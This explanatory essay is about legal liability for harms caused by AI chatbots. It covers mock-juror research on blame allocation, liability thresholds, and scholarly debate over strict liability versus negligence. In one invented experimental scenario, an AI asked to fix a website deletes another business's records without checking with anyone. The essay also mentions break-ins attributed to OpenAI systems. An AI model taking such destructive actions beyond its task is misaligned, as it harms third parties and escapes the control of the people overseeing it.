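OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert calculates that this would be 630,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure does not measure harm done by ChatGPT. But if it made one in a thousand of them worse, that would be 630 people, far more than are known to have sued.

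Most people with a small loss have no reason to hire a lawyer. Jake Moffatt could pursue Air Canada over a few hundred dollars because British Columbia has an inexpensive online tribunal. American injury lawyers usually take a share of the award instead of charging by the hour, so they look for serious injuries and defendants with money. As a result, deaths and large developers are probably overrepresented in the record of cases. A person may also never learn that a chatbot has given other people false information about them.

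Other disputes end in confidential settlements, like those with Character.AI and Google, and a company can settle before anyone files a complaint. Arbitration also keeps cases out of public view, as with Jeffery Battle's claim against Microsoft. Companies have good reason to settle claims they expect to lose, so those that reach judgment may be weaker than average, as Mark Walters's was. The share of decided cases that developers win would therefore be a poor guide to how often they are at fault.

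Law firms that represent plaintiffs publish many of the lists of cases, partly to attract clients. They have more reason to announce a new complaint than a dismissal. Firms that defend companies have the opposite incentive.

### How mock jurors blamed an AI system

Court records also cannot show how jurors would treat a chatbot they considered partly to blame, because an AI system cannot be a defendant and does not appear on a verdict form. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, an experiment with 199 people in the United States. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents. In all four, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the AI's user and the company that built and deployed the AI.

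| Accident | What happened | Answers that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan shared fake recordings of an influencer's voice, one of them made with AI, and a scammer used a recording to trick her husband into paying a ransom | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored the AI's advice to see a doctor and damaged his kidneys by fasting, which a friend had suggested | 9.5% |
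| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later repeated passages to other users, and the author lost a book deal | 39.6% |
| Data loss | An AI system asked to fix a restaurant's slow website deleted another business's records from the server they shared | 37.1% |

Participants first learned a simplified test for legal fault and divided 100 percent of the blame among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. They then learned that the AI could not legally be at fault, and divided the blame again among the other three. In the last round they also learned how the law would turn their percentages into money.

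About a third of the participants whose answers qualified for this analysis (69 of 190) blamed the AI in at least one accident. One of them gave it 65 percent of the fault for the data loss because it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first". People who attributed more planning, self-control or feeling to the AI systems they use were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI, so thinking of chatbots as human probably doesn't fully explain the blame.

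The more important result is how participants reassigned this blame once they could no longer assign it to the AI. Three participants first gave the same percentages for the leaked manuscript, then very different ones after the AI was removed as an option.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One participant, without the AI | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
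| Another participant, without the AI | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| A third participant, without the AI | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The participant whose final figure for the company was 55 percent moved all of the AI's blame to it. The one whose figure was 47 percent divided the AI's blame among the remaining parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third lowered the company's share and more than doubled the victim's. In a state that simply deducts the victim's share, that increase would cut the victim's maximum recovery from $90,000 to $75,000.

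Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". Some of the AI's blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 answers (73 percent) if the company should absorb all of it, but in only 26 of 95 (27 percent) if proportional sharing is acceptable. The lower figure is better evidence of unfairness, because when a defendant cannot pay, American law commonly divides that defendant's share among the other parties in the same proportional way.

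Even the lower figure may partly reflect jurors simply changing their minds, since no comparison group divided the blame twice with the AI still available to blame. About a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI came from the kidnapping and weight-loss accidents, where the facts did not prove that the company had contributed to the harm, so jurors who moved the AI's blame to the user in those cases may have been right.

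### Liability cliffs

A liability cliff is a point at which a small change in the percentages of fault a jury assigns greatly changes what someone receives or pays. The table shows how much a victim with a $100,000 loss could recover under four American rules, assuming the defendants can pay.

| Rule | Victim 49% at fault | Victim 50% at fault | Victim 51% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative negligence, which deducts the victim's share | $51,000 | $50,000 | $49,000 |
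| The same deduction, but nothing at 50% or more | $51,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The same deduction, but nothing at 51% or more | $51,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence, under which any fault bars recovery | $0 | $0 | $0 |

California reduces damages by the victim's share of the fault, however large, so the families suing OpenAI in San Francisco would not lose everything if a jury put most of the fault on the user. Since 2023, Florida has barred most negligence claims by people more than half at fault. Maryland still applies contributory negligence, which generally bars recovery by anyone even partly at fault.

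A small change in a defendant's share of the fault can also greatly change what it owes. Suppose a victim who did nothing wrong is awarded $100,000, and a company and a user with no money share the fault. If each defendant owes only its own share, a company with 50 percent of the fault pays $50,000. Some states make a defendant with at least 51 percent of the fault responsible for the whole award, so one more percentage point would raise the company's bill to $100,000. Under traditional joint and several liability, even a company with 1 percent of the fault could have to pay the full amount.

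A company's liability could depend heavily on how courts treat the AI's share of the blame. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury gave an employee 19 percent of the fault and the employer 45 percent. The court added the two together, which took the employer past the state's 60 percent threshold for joint liability. If the law treated an AI system like an employee, the AI's share would likewise be added to the company's, however jurors had divided the blame between them.

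#### Whether jurors try to avoid a cliff

A juror who knows about a cliff might change the percentages to help the victim. In the last round of the experiment, two-thirds of participants learned a rule with a cliff and the rest learned only rules without one. A calculator on the screen showed what each answer would mean in dollars.

Only 10 of 258 answers under a cliff rule crossed a threshold, as did 3 of 131 in the comparison group, which the researchers measured against the same thresholds. None of the four rules had a statistically clear effect by itself. Together, they raised the share of answers on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim by an estimated 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 7.6.

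None of those who crossed mentioned the money when explaining their new figures. One raised the company's share from 10 percent to exactly 51 by assuming that the company had assured the editor the manuscript would be safe. The description did not say this. Another lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent and gave the same reasons as before.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to invent fault just to make a rich company pay, but the evidence is limited. For the rule with a 51 percent threshold for defendants, the results are compatible with anything from a small drop to a rise of 14.9 points. Many participants were also too far from a threshold for a small change to matter, and none knew whether the user could pay. Reminders of their earlier answers may have discouraged participants from changing their minds. The researchers cite a 2012 study by Best and Donohue,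 which found that actual juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50 percent of the fault in states where this would bar recovery. That study only observed differences between states, so the rule may not have caused them.

All 199 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and they decided alone, without hearing witnesses or lawyers. None of the accidents involved a suicide, a shooting or a false accusation, so the percentages are a poor basis for predicting a trial like the Raine family's.

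The researchers propose joint and several liability for companies and users whose carelessness with generative AI causes a single injury. This would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user with no money, but not when it shifts to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers. It would also make a slightly careless small developer pay a much more careless user's share. The researchers acknowledge this drawback but think the stronger incentive to prevent harm justifies it.

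### Who should bear the loss

#### The case for making developers pay

Hilbert argues that responsibility follows from the way people build these models. Before training, someone chooses the objective function, which defines what the model learns to do well. People then select the training data, decide who may use the model and with what safeguards, and respond or fail to respond when it causes harm. A court can ask whose choices did most to make a harmful answer possible, even if nobody wanted that answer.

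A developer's later choices are more useful to a court than its initial choice to train a model to predict text. Most developers make that choice, so it does little to distinguish careful companies from careless ones. A decision to ignore repeated warnings about suicidal users is much better evidence of carelessness. Hilbert's approach also assigns some responsibility to users, and by itself it does not require a careful developer to pay.

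Other scholars favor strict liability. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for changes that would make companies responsible for their systems' conduct. In an essay for Noema magazine, Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to other unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, applies the same idea to OpenAI's break-ins. The comparison is more persuasive for those break-ins than for most chatbot answers because the break-ins harmed bystanders rather than users.

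Strict liability would also relieve victims of having to prove what went wrong inside a model. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many scholars think such proof will usually be infeasible. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, suggests another solution, which is to examine the conduct of the people who design and test a system rather than the technology itself. A family would not have to explain why ChatGPT produced particular words if it could show that staff had skipped an obvious safety test. But it would still need the company's records and an expert to interpret them, which Walters lacked.

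#### The case against strict liability

The main objection to strict liability is that it could drive useful products off the market. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence because it can take account of a risky activity's benefits to outsiders. Suppose a medical chatbot produces benefits worth $100 million a year, of which its developer keeps $20 million as profit, and causes $30 million in injuries despite reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer loses $10 million a year and withdraws the chatbot, although it does far more good than harm. The chatbot stays available under negligence, but the injured people bear the $30 million themselves.

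Supporters of strict liability can reply that the developer could charge more, since many of those who benefit are its customers. The objection also depends on the size of the benefits. If they totaled only $25 million, the chatbot would do more harm than good, yet a careful developer would keep selling it under a negligence rule. It would not have to pay for the injuries, since courts rarely find a company negligent simply for offering a product. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that deep disagreement about AI's risks makes liability indispensable. One reason to agree is that a company confident in its model's safety should expect to pay little in damages.

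Gans (2026), in *Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI*, models a service that ordinary customers, attackers and defenders all buy at the same price. Liability raises that price, which can reduce wasteful spending on attack and defence but also exclude productive customers. Compensation can make matters worse if potential victims then spend less on protecting themselves. In a version with a single provider, the best rule may make the provider pay for part of the harm but never all of it. This is a theoretical result about misuse such as hacking and applies less well to a chatbot that harms its own user.

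Insurance is another point of dispute. In a 1944 opinion about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, the California judge Roger Traynor reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. Geistfeld answers that customers can then pay twice for the same protection, since many already have insurance that covers an injury. Strict liability would then hurt the people it is supposed to help unless the gain in safety exceeded the extra cost. The objection is weaker for people with little insurance and for losses that ordinary policies don't cover.

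The Volokh Conspiracy warns that AI companies may be unable to buy liability insurance. The richest could survive without it, but new competitors might not. It also warns that jurors may wrongly decide that a safer design was possible. One mock juror raised the company's share of fault for the weight-loss accident from zero to 10 percent after wondering whether the AI could have asked more questions about the man's health. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues more broadly that lawsuits are inefficient and delay better products. But negligence suits are expensive too, and usually require more evidence about the company's conduct.

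#### Different rules for different harms

The two sides are closer on product design than they appear. The newsletter Hyperdimensional explains that an influential 1998 guide for American judges recommends weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which is much like asking whether the maker was careful. A family that sues over a design defect under this test may therefore have to prove nearly as much as in a negligence case.

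In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) reject a single rule for all AI and would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the setting. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue would replace lawsuits over certain harms with a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, which pays injured employees fixed benefits whether or not the employer was careless. Injured people would no longer have to prove fault, but they would lose the right to sue in state court over any harm the scheme covered. Logue would not extend the scheme to financial or legal advice, so a person who lost money by following a chatbot's investment tips would still need to show that someone had broken a legal duty.
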